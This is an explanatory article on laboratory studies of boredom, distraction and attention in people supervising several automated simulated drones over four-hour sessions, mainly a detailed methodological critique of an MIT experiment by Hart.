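# Boredom and distraction in long-duration laboratory studies of multi-drone supervision

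## Why supervising automated drones can be boring

In long-duration laboratory studies of multi-drone supervision, one person monitors several highly automated simulated drones for two to four hours and has very little to do. This research is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The earliest experiments came from the Humans and Automation Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 2010, where the engineer Mary Cummings and her students wanted to know what happens to operators once drones can mostly fly themselves. There are few of these experiments, and many of their questions come from older work on radar watchkeeping, workload and boredom.

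### From flying to supervising

A pilot who flies one aircraft by hand has something to do every few seconds. Automation removes that work in layers. An autopilot holds the course and height. Route-planning software then chooses the course, and in the most automated systems a scheduler decides which vehicle goes where and revises the plan as things change. The operator still does what designers cannot or will not automate, such as setting the mission's aims, approving a plan, or deciding whether to fire on a target.

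Engineers call this job supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for, and watches over, a computer that controls the vehicles or process. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, an MIT master's thesis (Hart, 2010), quotes a standard definition in which the operator is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". The operator therefore receives information all the time but needs to act only now and then.

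Some drone operations already leave the operator little to do for much of a flight. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights at the front in which the operator marks an area on a map, then software plans routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission. The delivery company Wing reports that its individual flights need no human interaction because the system plans its routes, runs its own health checks and flags problems.

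In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing lets one remote pilot operate up to 100 small drones at once, while the agency's certificate for Zipline, another drone company, sets the limit at ten. But *Drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026), an article in the trade publication AIN, describes a pilot flying under such a waiver today as managing perhaps a handful of flights at once.

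Each additional drone adds work in proportion to how often it needs a person. If each drone needs one minute of attention every two hours, someone supervising four drones is busy for two minutes of each hour and waits for the other fifty-eight.

Military crews already spent long periods waiting when Hart wrote, though a whole team operated a single drone. The average pilot's shift lasted twelve hours in the US Air Force and eight in the Army. In MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, Cummings explains that a crew might keep a drone over a house and wait for someone to enter or leave. Hart cites a study of crews flying the Predator, an armed Air Force drone, in which 92 percent of pilots reported moderate to total boredom. Even a four-hour shift left crews tired and bored.

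### Too little work

Task load is the amount of work the system demands of the operator, and workload is how busy the operator feels. The two usually rise and fall together, but workload also depends on the person, so an experimenter can set only the task load exactly. Someone who is easily overwhelmed may find a moderate task load heavy, and a restless person on a quiet shift may invent things to do.

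The usual prediction that operators with too little to do will perform poorly comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908. The law originally related performance to arousal, roughly how alert someone is, and later writers replaced arousal with workload. The hypothesis is that performance is worst when arousal or workload is very low or very high and best somewhere in between, so the graph looks like an upside-down U. Performance suffers at the high end because people have more to do than they can manage, and at the low end, according to one account, because they become complacent.

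The high end of the curve has good support. Hart cites several studies of supervisory control in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 percent of the time. The low end had much less support. In one study that Hart cites, American air traffic controllers made a high percentage of their planning and attention errors when traffic was simple. This fits the curve, but because the figure is a share of errors rather than an error rate, it may only mean that controllers spend many of their hours in simple traffic.

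Critics have also complained that the curve predicts very little. Arousal may not be a single quantity, and without an agreed scale nobody can say in advance where the peak should lie, so it is easy to fit the curve to a result afterwards. Hart set out to test the low end of the curve in a four-hour experiment, which Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) later published as *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The experiment compared three low levels of task load and assumed that workload would follow task load. That assumption is a weak point because it fails if people with too little to do find more to do.

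### Watching for rare events

Psychologists had studied a similar job since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer the observers watched their screens, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, he built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test and had people watch it for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more gradually.

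This is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting or responding to rare events as a watch goes on. Many later experiments found it too, and in most of them the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes. People also respond more slowly as the watch continues. Researchers still dispute the cause.

Some of Mackworth's other results apply directly to drone control rooms. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on their performance could reduce or even remove the decline in people's vigilance, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call seems like a distraction, so there was already reason in 1948 to doubt that operators do best by staring at the screen without a pause.

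### Bored, distracted, or both

People often use "bored" and "distracted" as if they meant the same thing, and an experiment on either has to separate them.

In *The Unengaged Mind*, Eastwood and colleagues (2012) define boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". In their fuller definition, a bored person cannot focus on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would require, is aware of this failure, and blames the surroundings for it. A drone supervisor in a quiet third hour fits this description well, because they have to keep watching a screen that has almost nothing to engage with.

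According to *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), a lack of meaning also causes boredom, independently of any trouble with attention, and too much stimulation can bore people as well as too little. If so, giving an idle operator pointless extra clicks may keep them busy without making them less bored.

Boredom in this sense is a temporary feeling, whereas boredom proneness is a lasting personal tendency to become bored, which researchers measure by questionnaire. A person's score does not determine how bored they will be on a particular afternoon. In *Boredom and Attention*, Hunter and Eastwood (2018) found that the tendency and the momentary feeling had different relationships with the ability to sustain attention. They suggest that the tendency may reflect how able or willing someone is to keep attending, whereas the momentary feeling may result from difficulty in doing so. A proneness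 questionnaire completed before a mission therefore cannot replace a measure of how bored people were during it.

In the drone experiments, distraction means behaviour that an observer can see. An operator is distracted while not attending to the interface at all, for instance while reading or asleep. An operator who watches the map for an hour, longing for the shift to end, but answers every alert immediately is bored but attentive. Another who is absorbed in a novel and misses two alerts is distracted, though not bored.

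Video can show an operator reading a novel, but not the longing to do something else, or that an operator facing the screen is thinking about dinner. Measures of distraction based on video therefore undercount lapses of attention, and the size of the undercount can't be determined from the recordings.

### What a short test leaves out

Despite extensive research on vigilance, four-hour studies of simulated drone supervision were needed, partly because earlier tests had far more events. The classic tests gave people a signal about every two minutes, often among many more background events that they had to inspect. Hart describes a 28-minute sonar test that sounded about ten target tones a minute. In the four-hour drone experiment, the system required an input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, so the quietest version required about eight in the whole session.

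Long sessions alone are less novel. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and associates in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and had no other task. Their performance declined only slightly or not at all over time, although they missed many signals.

The larger difference is what the person is free to do between events. In a typical vigilance test, the signal is brief and the next one may come at any moment, so anyone who looks away risks missing it. When background events came at regular intervals, people could rest between them, but only for seconds. A supervisor who expects ten quiet minutes can read, talk to a colleague or get something to eat, and may miss nothing if they look back in time. Whether they do depends on their habits and judgement, which a half-hour test with a flashing light doesn't measure.

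A detection score also doesn't show why someone missed a signal. *The vigilance decrement* points out that someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams for part of a watch will report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms. The totals would look much the same for an observer who watched the screen steadily but became less sensitive to the signals and more reluctant to report them. Distinguishing the two cases requires observing the person as well as counting their responses.

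The MIT researchers let participants have phones, books, snacks and one another's company, as they might on a dull shift, and filmed them throughout. *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review of boredom research, later called for more naturalistic experiments like this. Long sessions with little to do make these experiments realistic, but they also weaken the statistics. A mission with eight required inputs gives only eight chances to see whether someone responded well, and a session that fills half a day makes it hard to recruit many people.

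The studies examine how people spend the hours when they have almost nothing to do, whether time spent distracted worsens their performance, and whether it was possible to predict who would do badly.

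## The four-hour MIT mission and the work operators made for themselves

Hart ran her experiment on an MIT simulator called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). One operator supervises four unmanned vehicles: a boat, two unarmed aircraft and an armed helicopter. The vehicles search a map for hidden, moving targets, follow the ones they find, and destroy any that are hostile. The operator adds jobs to a common list, and an automated planner divides them among the vehicles. The operator doesn't steer and can't assign a job to a particular vehicle.

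### What the planner does and what it leaves to the operator

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a planner that works like an auction. Each vehicle's computer calculates how much a job would improve the score of that vehicle's own plan and bids that amount. The highest bid wins the job. With four vehicles and ten jobs, the planner produces a complete schedule in less than a second. It also plots routes, steers around obstacles and sends vehicles back to base for fuel.

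The planner can't look far ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with the length of the route. A vehicle with time to spare therefore plans its search only four waypoints at a time, and may keep searching nearby ground while distant areas go unsearched. An operator can correct this by marking a remote spot as a search task. When Cummings and colleagues tested the system, human guidance improved its performance by up to 50 percent, but didn't significantly improve tasks that needed fast, exact calculation.

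An operator who wants something to do can also nearly always find a place worth searching. For each cell of the map, the software stores a probability p that the cell hides an undiscovered target. After a vehicle observes a fraction f of the cell, p falls to p × (1 − f), so observing half the cell halves the probability. Because targets move, the software lets probability spread from cell to cell over time. Areas that a vehicle has cleared gradually become doubtful again, and the operator sees doubtful areas in grey.

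To create a search task, the operator right-clicks on the map, sets a priority and chooses the period in which a vehicle should begin. When a vehicle detects a target, a window opens, and the operator drags the view until the target's symbol appears. The operator then labels the target hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority based on chat messages from a simulated command centre. Participants only had to recognise a symbol, which differs from the work of real crews, who have to interpret camera images. The vehicles return periodically to hostile and unknown targets to track them, and the operator can ignore friendly ones.

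A vehicle starts a new task only after the operator accepts a schedule that includes it, a step called a replan. A button blinks when the planner has a proposal to review, and clicking it opens a screen that compares the current and proposed schedules. The operator can accept the proposal, cancel, or drag in tasks that the planner left out, though adding one task may push out another. Operators can also open this screen at any time.

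When the armed helicopter sights a hostile target, a launch window opens, and the operator must find the target in the view and click a red button to approve the shot. In between, the command centre sends chat messages that request search tasks in particular places or ask questions, such as how many targets the operator has found. A tone sounds when each message arrives, and the chat box blinks until the operator clicks on it.

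### Slowing the mission down

Cummings, Clare and Hart had already used the simulator for much busier missions in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Those missions lasted ten minutes, and the planner prompted participants to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At the 120-second interval, even participants who consistently followed the prompts replanned more often than they were prompted to. Hart took this as a sign that people find it hard to stay at a low workload, and she designed the four-hour mission to see what they would do with far less to do.

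| | Ten-minute study | Hart's four-hour study |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a vehicle to cross the map | A couple of minutes | Almost an hour |
| Hidden targets | 10 | 4 |
| Hostile targets | 5 | 2 |
| Prompts to replan | Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds | Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes |
| Utilization the designers aimed for | About 70 percent | About 10 percent |

Hart describes the vehicles as ten times slower, although her crossing times imply a larger difference. To keep anyone from finishing early, she also had the simulator release one target at the start of each hour, so an operator who searched the whole map in the first hour would find one target at most. Participants didn't know that the targets were released hourly.

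The only planned difference between participants was how often the planner prompted them to replan. Hart assigned each person to one of three intervals between prompts, and even the shortest gave about 24 prompts in a session. She predicted from the earlier study and some pilot runs that people would be busy 15 percent of the time at the shortest interval, 10 percent at the middle one and 5 percent at the longest.

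### The participants and the room

Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, but software failures spoiled the data of nine. The remaining 19 men and 11 women were aged 19 to 32, with an average age of 23. Forty-three percent had military experience. Sixteen of the original 39 had also taken part in the ten-minute study, and Hart gave the other 23 about an hour and a half of training on the faster version so that everyone had similar practice.

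The crashes shrank the sample and interrupted sessions that were supposed to be monotonous. Hart doesn't report how many people each interval group lost. If frequent replanning made a crash more likely, the nine would include some of the busiest operators.

Participants sat together in a mock control room, though they ran separate missions that needed no coordination. They had their phones, books and snacks, along with magazines and a spare screen each with internet access. Hart points out that real control rooms also hold several people with different jobs. But sharing a room complicates the statistics, because one talkative person can change how three people spend the afternoon, and tests on 30 participants usually assume that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's.

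Hart paid each participant $125 and offered a $250 gift card for the best score. She believed the prize, which a working crew wouldn't have, drew more effort from people than she had expected in a study of boredom. But unlike a real crew, her participants didn't face the consequences of missing a target.

Whenever an operator went to the toilet, the experimenter paused the simulation, then told them on their return that nothing had happened. The pauses protected the data, but they meant that no target could appear while the operator was away, whereas real drones keep flying. The pauses also gave operators a short rest during which they could not miss anything. Mackworth's radar experiments had shown that a break could restore vigilance, although his breaks lasted half an hour.

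Participants knew they were being filmed, and the experimenters came in four times to check on them. Four hours is also a short time to be bored. Lawrence Spinetta, a former commander of a Predator squadron, told MIT News that drone missions can run for months without a day of rest. Someone doing an unfamiliar task once, on camera and for a prize, will probably try harder than someone who has been watching the same house for over two months.

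### How Hart scored a mission

The target finding score combines how many targets a participant found with how quickly. It runs from 0 to 4, and lower is better. For each target, Hart divided the time the participant took to find it by the time it was available. A ratio of 0.25 means the participant found the target a quarter of the way through that period. She then divided by the number of targets found, and gave a score of 4 to anyone who found none.

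Hart's definition includes only the targets that a participant found. Taken literally, that makes the score an ordinary average of ratios, which can't exceed 1, yet the worst score in her data is 1.3. The numbers do make sense if each missed target counts as a ratio of 1:

finding score = (d₁/a₁ + d₂/a₂ + d₃/a₃ + d₄/a₄) ÷ F

This is a reconstruction, but it produces the right maximum, because a person who finds a single target at the last moment scores 4 ÷ 1. It also penalizes missed targets steeply. If an operator takes a quarter of the available period to find each target they find, they score 0.25 for finding all four, 0.58 for three, and 3.25 for one. Finding only two gives a score of at least 1, however fast the operator is. The 27 people with a score averaged 0.43, so most of them must have found three or four targets.

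The hostile destruction score works the same way for the two hostile targets, using the time taken to destroy each one and dividing by the number destroyed. It runs from 0 to 2, lower scores are again better, and anyone who destroyed neither target gets a 2. Under the reconstructed formula, people who destroyed both targets score between 0 and 1, and people who destroyed one score between 1 and 2. Hart's participants did fall into three separate clusters, with scores from 0.01 to 2.0 and an average of 0.88.

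Hart calculated the target tracking percentage by dividing the time the vehicles spent tracking targets by the time they could have spent tracking them after first finding each one. An operator who finds one target late and keeps track of it can therefore score 100 percent. The average was 97 percent and the lowest score was 80, so this measure hardly separates good operators from bad ones. Tracking also depends mostly on the planner. Hart left it out of her overall performance score, which adds the finding score to twice the destruction score and runs from 0 to 8. The best participant scored 0.23 and the worst 5.3.

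Luck affects these scores more than it would in a busier mission, because there were only two hostile targets to destroy and one unlucky position can move a participant from the best cluster to the middle one. The last target appeared with an hour to go, and a vehicle on the wrong side of the map might need most of that hour to reach it. Hart also lists as a source of error that the missions differed somewhat in how many hidden hostile targets they contained and when these appeared.

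### Four minutes of required work

Utilization is the percentage of mission time an operator spends acting on the interface. Hart counted time spent in the windows for replanning, search tasks, target identification and launch approval, and time spent reading or answering chat messages, but not time spent watching the map.

She then divided utilization into two parts. Required utilization covers what the mission demanded, such as responding to prompts, identifying targets and approving launches. Self-imposed utilization covers what participants chose to add: extra replans, unrequested search tasks, and changes to the labels of targets they had already identified. Required work varied slightly between participants, because those who found more targets had more to identify.

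The mission required participants to be busy for an average of 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were actually busy for 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes. They had chosen to do roughly five times as much work as the mission demanded. (MIT News gave the required share as 5 percent, which is the total utilization that Hart had predicted for the quietest group.)

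The system required almost no work from participants, but they made plenty for themselves. On average, a participant made 190 replans that the planner hadn't prompted, or about one every 75 seconds, and created 180 search tasks that the command centre hadn't requested. Even the least active participant made 46 extra replans. Dividing the time spent on self-imposed work by the number of actions gives an average of less than four seconds per action.

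All this extra activity swamped the difference between the groups:

| Replan prompt | Required utilization | Required work in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 2.41 percent | 5.8 minutes |
| Every 20 minutes | 1.69 percent | 4.1 minutes |
| Every 30 minutes | 1.58 percent | 3.8 minutes |

The groups differed significantly in required utilization (p < 0.001), as Hart intended, but the most heavily loaded group had only two more minutes of required work than the least loaded one over the four hours. Total utilization varied far more from person to person, with a standard deviation equivalent to about eight minutes. Hart found no significant difference between the groups in total (p = 0.94) or self-imposed utilization (p = 0.80). An operator who opens the schedule every minute or so will barely notice whether the planner prompts them to do it every ten minutes or every thirty.

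This prevented the planned comparison. Hart had assumed that workload would follow task load, but the three groups had much the same workload despite their different prompts. Any difference in their scores could have shown an effect of the prompts, but not how people perform at the low end of the Yerkes-Dodson curve.

Hart concluded that participants gravitated towards a common level of activity because people crave at least a moderate workload. There is good evidence that the intervals didn't produce the 15, 10 and 5 percent she predicted, because differences that large would have been easy to see. The evidence for a common level is much weaker. Individuals ranged from 5 to 18 percent. Also, if people top up their work to a preferred level, those with less required work should add more of their own. The groups' required work differed by only two minutes, so the experiment couldn't show whether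 people did this or added a similar amount regardless of what the mission required.

Participants may have had reasons other than boredom for the extra work. There was a prize for the best score, and a graph in the interface compared the mission's current score with the score the planner predicted. Whenever the prediction was higher, participants had a reason to open the schedule and accept a new plan. The planner's search was short-sighted, so they also had good reason to distrust it, and they didn't know that a target might stay hidden until the next hour. A conscientious operator who found nothing would naturally keep marking new places to search. Hart classed this as self-imposed work because no message had requested it, but deciding where to search was one of the operator's main jobs.

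The extra work appeared again in a later experiment on the same simulator. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested nine MIT students in two four-hour sessions each and measured total utilization of 14.6 percent, when the task required 2.1 percent. They offered the same $250 prize, so their result is no better evidence of whether participants did the extra work out of boredom or to win. An experimenter could test this by paying half the participants a flat fee instead of offering them the prize, and seeing whether they still replanned every minute or so.

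Participants didn't feel busy. Their average rating after the session was 1.9 on a five-point scale where 1 meant idle and 2 meant not busy. Voluntary clicking took up only 23 minutes of the four-hour session, and the recordings show that people spent much of the remaining time on other things.

### The comparison with the busier mission

Hart's own groups were too similar to compare, so she turned to the ten-minute study, in which utilization had ranged from 30 to 70 percent. She compared 31 results from its 45-second condition, in which people had performed best, with those of her own 30 participants. She converted the finding and destruction scores from both studies to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best.

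Participants in Hart's four-hour mission and the ten-minute study had broadly similar scores for finding targets, but scores for destroying them were more spread out in the four-hour mission. Over a third of Hart's participants destroyed every hostile target they could, and five destroyed none. In the ten-minute study, nobody destroyed all the hostile targets, but even the four worst participants destroyed one each. Hart concluded that some people perform at their best under low workload and others at their worst.

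The number of targets could produce the same pattern even if workload had no effect. Hart's participants had two hostile targets to destroy, while those in the ten-minute study had five. If every operator in both studies had a 60 percent chance of destroying each hostile target, 36 percent of those with two targets would destroy both and 16 percent would destroy neither. With five targets, only 8 percent would destroy them all and 1 percent would destroy none. In a group of 30 with two targets each, about eleven people would have a perfect result and five would destroy nothing, which is very close to what Hart found. Real chances differ between people and between targets, but the example shows that having few targets can easily produce extreme scores.

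Hart's vehicles were also much slower, and her sessions were 24 times as long. Some of her participants had already taken part in the ten-minute study, and the rest had trained on its faster version, so they came to the four-hour mission with more practice. Using the best condition from the ten-minute study makes the comparison harder on the four-hour group, which strengthens Hart's argument that low workload needn't ruin performance. But nobody can tell from these data how much of any difference came from workload and how much from speed, duration, practice or the number of targets.

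The ten-minute study by Cummings and colleagues contained a better comparison, because the same people worked at all three replanning rates in the same short mission. It found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and worsen the system's overall performance. This finding concerns the high-workload end of the Yerkes-Dodson curve, for which there was already good evidence.

Hart's thesis contradicts itself about the low end of the curve. In the results on utilization, she writes that her design neither confirmed nor disconfirmed the curve, since the groups had the same workload. In the conclusion, she writes that the curve "does not hold true for low workload" in this kind of supervisory control. Her earlier judgement is right. A plot of her participants' utilization against performance showed no upside-down U, but it covered only utilization from 5 to 18 percent, where the curve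 predicts only a rise. Participants with higher utilization tended to find and destroy targets sooner, which fits the curve, although it may only mean that keener operators both worked harder and did better.

Some of her participants had less than six minutes of required work in four hours and still destroyed both hostile targets quickly, which is evidence against the simpler belief that a job with very little required work must lead to poor performance. But they had also kept themselves busier than the mission required, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have done if they had only waited for the prompts.

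## How attention was coded from video and how operators spent it

The average participant spent about 27 minutes of the four-hour session acting on the interface, and the simulator's log covers only that time. To find out what participants did the rest of the time, Hart filmed them and classified every part of each session as one of three attention states.

An operator in directed attention appears focused and does nothing except watch or use the interface. In divided attention, the operator faces the interface while also doing something else. In distracted attention, the operator isn't attending to the interface at all. Hart split divided and distracted attention further, according to whether the competing activity was physical, social or cognitive:

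| Competing activity | Divided attention | Distracted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Snacking or stretching while facing the map | Sleeping |
| Social | Talking over a shoulder while facing the map | Talking with their back to the screen |
| Cognitive | Playing Minesweeper on the same screen as the map | Reading a book, email or phone messages |

### From notes to percentages

The coders entered a time-stamped note in video software whenever a participant began doing something new. The time until the next note counted towards that state. Suppose ten minutes of video produced these notes (the example is invented):

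| Time | Note | State | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Watches the map | Directed | 2:30 |
| 2:30 | Eats crisps, still watching | Divided, physical | 1:30 |
| 4:00 | Reads email on the spare screen | Distracted, cognitive | 3:30 |
| 7:30 | Turns back and answers a message | Directed | 1:00 |
| 8:30 | Chats while facing the map | Divided, social | 0:30 |
| 9:00 | Turns round to talk | Distracted, social | 1:00 |

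Directed attention totals 3 minutes 30 seconds, or 35 percent of the ten minutes. Divided attention accounts for 20 percent and distracted attention for 45 percent.

The percentages don't show how long each spell lasted. If this operator had looked up from the email for two seconds every half minute, the six glances would have cut the distracted share by only 2 percentage points, but a blinking button would have gone unseen for at most half a minute instead of up to three and a half minutes. The length of each spell can be recovered from the notes if the coders logged each glance, but not from a four-hour average.

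### How participants spent the four hours

Hart had expected people to cope with boredom by multitasking, so that divided attention would take up the most time and directed attention the least. In fact, divided attention took up the least:

| State | Average share | Average time | Range between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 34 percent | 82 minutes | 10 to 75 percent |
| Divided | 22 percent | 53 minutes | 9 to 55 percent |
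| Distracted | 44 percent | 106 minutes | 7 to 79 percent |

The least distracted participant spent about 17 minutes away from the mission, and the most distracted spent more than three hours.

Cognitive distraction alone, which included reading books, doing homework, checking email and using phones, took 29 percent of the time, or about 70 minutes. Participants turned away to talk for 9 percent of the time and to eat or sleep for 6 percent, though one slept for nearly half an hour.

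Participants were distracted for 44 percent of the time and faced the interface for the other 56 percent, so Hart's statement that operators spent the majority of their time distracted is incorrect. Her tests showed that they spent significantly less time in divided attention than in directed attention or distracted. The difference between distracted and directed time was less certain (p = 0.098) and did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.026 that she had set to account for multiple comparisons. With only thirty participants, who varied this much, the results can't establish that operators in general would spend more time distracted than directed.

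Even during directed attention, participants mostly watched the interface. If they did all 27 minutes of their clicking and typing in that time, they still spent about 55 more minutes only looking at it.

Hart suggests that people may have multitasked so little because doing two things at once takes extra effort. A simpler explanation is that the room had a spare monitor, so anyone who wanted to read or play had no reason to do it on top of the map. Cognitive activities on the mission screen took only 1 percent of the time. With a single monitor, some of this browsing might have counted as divided attention.

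Most divided attention, 17 of the 22 percentage points, was physical. Hart's examples include yawning, fidgeting and scratching, which need not stop anyone from following a slow-moving map. If operators doing these things attended about as well as those who sat still, the 34 percent figure for directed attention is too low. It would be safer to combine directed and divided attention when estimating how long operators attended to the mission, and to use directed attention alone only when estimating how long they did nothing else.

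### The decline after the first hour

Directed attention fell as the session went on. Hart compared each participant's share of directed attention in the four hours and found a large difference between hours (F = 21.95, p < 0.001). She gives the differences between hours, which together with the overall average of 34 percent imply approximately these levels:

| Hour | Directed attention | Minutes in that hour |
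|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 percent | 28 |
| 2 | 34 percent | 20 |
| 3 | 27 percent | 16 |
| 4 | 29 percent | 17 |

About two-thirds of the fall in directed attention came between the first and second hours. By Hart's own figures, most of the fall happened before the second half of the mission, although she concludes that attention declined especially in that half. Directed attention levelled off after the third hour, and the slight rise in the fourth could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

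The evidence for the smaller changes between hours is weaker than it looks. Hart describes her comparisons as Tukey tests, which correct for multiple comparisons, but the p-values in her appendix are uncorrected. Four hours make six pairs, so a simple correction would multiply each p-value by six. The first hour would still differ clearly from all the others, but the p-value for the fall between the second and third hours would rise from 0.008 to 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

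Hart treats this fall as a vigilance decrement, but *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) describes that decrement as typically a steady drop in accuracy. Hart measured where people looked, not how accurate they were. An operator might watch the map less without missing anything that matters, or miss more and more while watching it constantly.

Participants also had little to detect by eye, because the interface announced new targets and requests. Looking away therefore did less harm to performance than it did for Mackworth's radar observers, who had no such alerts.

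Change in reaction time over the session is a better test of vigilance. Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased" over the four hours. Taken literally, this means participants responded faster while watching less, which is the opposite of a vigilance decrement. Practice could explain it. But the same sentence also reports the decline in directed attention, so the wording may have been loose, and the researchers may have meant that responses got worse.

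The timing is also inconclusive, because a typical vigilance decrement is complete so early that an average for the first hour would hide nearly all of it. The slower fall that Hart recorded could have several causes. *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* (2026) notes that over time on a task, motivation can fall while boredom, mind wandering and the use of unrelated media increase.

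People may also have learned that the mission needed little watching. Several participants in the later experiment by Mkrtchyan and colleagues said that once they knew the interface, they could monitor it less and still feel that they were meeting their objectives. Someone who looks away for this reason is judging how much attention the task needs, and may be right. Hart's result is therefore accurately described as a fall in directed attention. Calling it a vigilance decrement would imply that people were also getting worse at the job.

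### Whether the coders could be relied on

Three raters coded five of the 30 recordings and agreed completely. Hart credits the objective coding rules for this agreement. Such rules do help because it's easier to agree that an operator has his back to the screen than that he looks bored.

Five recordings are still a small sample. If raters would disagree about ten of the 30 recordings, five chosen at random would include none of those ten about 11 percent of the time. Hart doesn't explain how she chose the five, or whether the complete agreement extended to exactly when each activity began and ended. Timing matters most for brief activities. A yawn lasts a few seconds, but it adds a minute to divided attention if the coder waits a minute before noting that the person is watching again.

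The rules also leave some cases unclear. Hart counts a glance at a neighbour as divided attention, but operators in that category should be looking at the interface, and she says anyone who isn't is distracted. Checking a phone is distraction if the operator doesn't look back at the interface, but she doesn't say how often they must look back for it to count as something else.

A single camera covered all three people in each session. Hart lists this as a source of error and recommends separate views that show each operator's face and whatever is distracting them. Raters watching the same unclear picture can agree with one another and still be wrong about where someone was looking.

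The reporting also contains small errors. Hart writes that one successful participant stayed alert by reading a book and spent 36 percent of her time in divided attention. The table of top performers lists that 36 percent as distracted attention, which is how the coding rules count reading. In Hart's table, the runner-up was directed for 45 percent of the time and distracted for 37 percent. Mkrtchyan and colleagues reverse these two figures, while Mastracchio and colleagues put his distraction at almost one-third. These discrepancies hardly affect the group averages, but they matter for any argument based on how one person divided his time.

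The simulator's log independently supports the video coding. Participants who were coded as distracted for more of the time made fewer unprompted replans (a correlation of −0.69) and created fewer unrequested search tasks (−0.68). Some relationship was bound to appear, because operators can't create search tasks while reading a book, but it would have been much weaker if the coding had been badly wrong.

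Mkrtchyan and colleagues later gave each operator their own camera and had two researchers code the recordings. They counted operators as distracted only if they weren't positioned to see the interface, for instance because they had turned their chair around or were working on a laptop. Hart's definition was broader, so some of the difference in recorded distraction between the two experiments could be due to the coding.

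### Facing the screen and thinking about something else

*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) defines mind wandering as a shift of thought away from the current task or surroundings towards "self-generated thoughts and feelings", and cites estimates that it takes up between a quarter and a half of waking life. No recording can show mind wandering, and Hart's 82 minutes of directed attention must have included some.

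Even equipment much more sensitive than a video camera has trouble detecting mind wandering. Zhu and Lin (2026), in *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving*, recorded 48 people for an hour in a driving simulator. They tracked eyes, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and muscle activity, and every two to three minutes asked participants how much they had been thinking about the driving. They then trained models to infer each answer from the data recorded in the seconds before the question.

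The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. It detected only 44 percent of the moments when drivers reported mind wandering and wrongly flagged 34 percent of those when they reported being focused. Zhu and Lin contrast this with distraction involving a visible head turn, which other researchers often detect with over 90 percent accuracy. Hart's method likewise suits visible behaviour.

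Drivers reported mind wandering in about 40 percent of the moments that Zhu and Lin analysed. If the same share applied to Hart's participants while they were in directed attention, they would have been both looking at the mission and thinking about it for only about 20 percent of the session. The figure could be lower, because drivers have to keep steering and drone supervisors don't. According to *Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering*, Casner and Schooler found in 2015 that people in an aviation task tended to let their minds wander more when everything seemed under control, as it did for most of Hart's mission. The figure could also be higher, because Hart's participants could pick up a phone whenever they got bored, while people who aren't allowed to do that may daydream in front of the screen.

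Mind wandering could also affect the hourly trend. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) cites direct evidence that people have more thoughts unrelated to the task as their performance declines, even over short periods. If this happened in Hart's sessions, attention to the mission fell further than the video shows.

Eye tracking would at least show where on the map an operator was looking, but it may not reliably show whether the operator's mind was wandering. Faber, D'Mello and colleagues recorded the gaze of 132 adults during seven six-minute tasks and found that the signs of mind wandering differed from task to task. Most eye-tracking research on mind wandering has used reading, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (2025), so measures developed in that research may not work for operators watching a map.

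*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes an experiment closer to drone supervision. Twelve people watched recordings of two robots while a tracker followed their eyes, then replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained them. One participant had become bored when a robot got stuck and started paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object. Another couldn't tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had made them "fake remember". The sessions lasted eight minutes, and Zhou and colleagues had participants talk aloud to the robots to keep them engaged, so the experiment avoided the boredom that Hart wanted to study. None of these experiments compared people's gaze or posture with their reported thoughts over several hours of quiet monitoring.

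### Looking away and still noticing

Hart's coding can also make people seem less attentive than they were. The spare monitor stood beside the mission screen. Someone reading email there was coded as distracted under her rules, but could hear the tone of a new message, may have seen a button blinking at the edge of their vision, and could glance at the map. MIT News described distracted operators as facing away from the computer screen, which doesn't fit many of those browsing the internet on the spare monitor.

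The reaction times suggest that many participants stayed aware of the mission. Participants took an average of 8.6 seconds to click the button when the planner prompted them to replan, and even the slowest participant averaged 27 seconds. If operators noticed nothing while distracted and each distracted spell lasted ten minutes, 44 percent of prompts would arrive during a spell and go unanswered for an average of five minutes, making the overall average delay more than two minutes. For that average to be 8.6 seconds, each spell would have to last less than 40 seconds.

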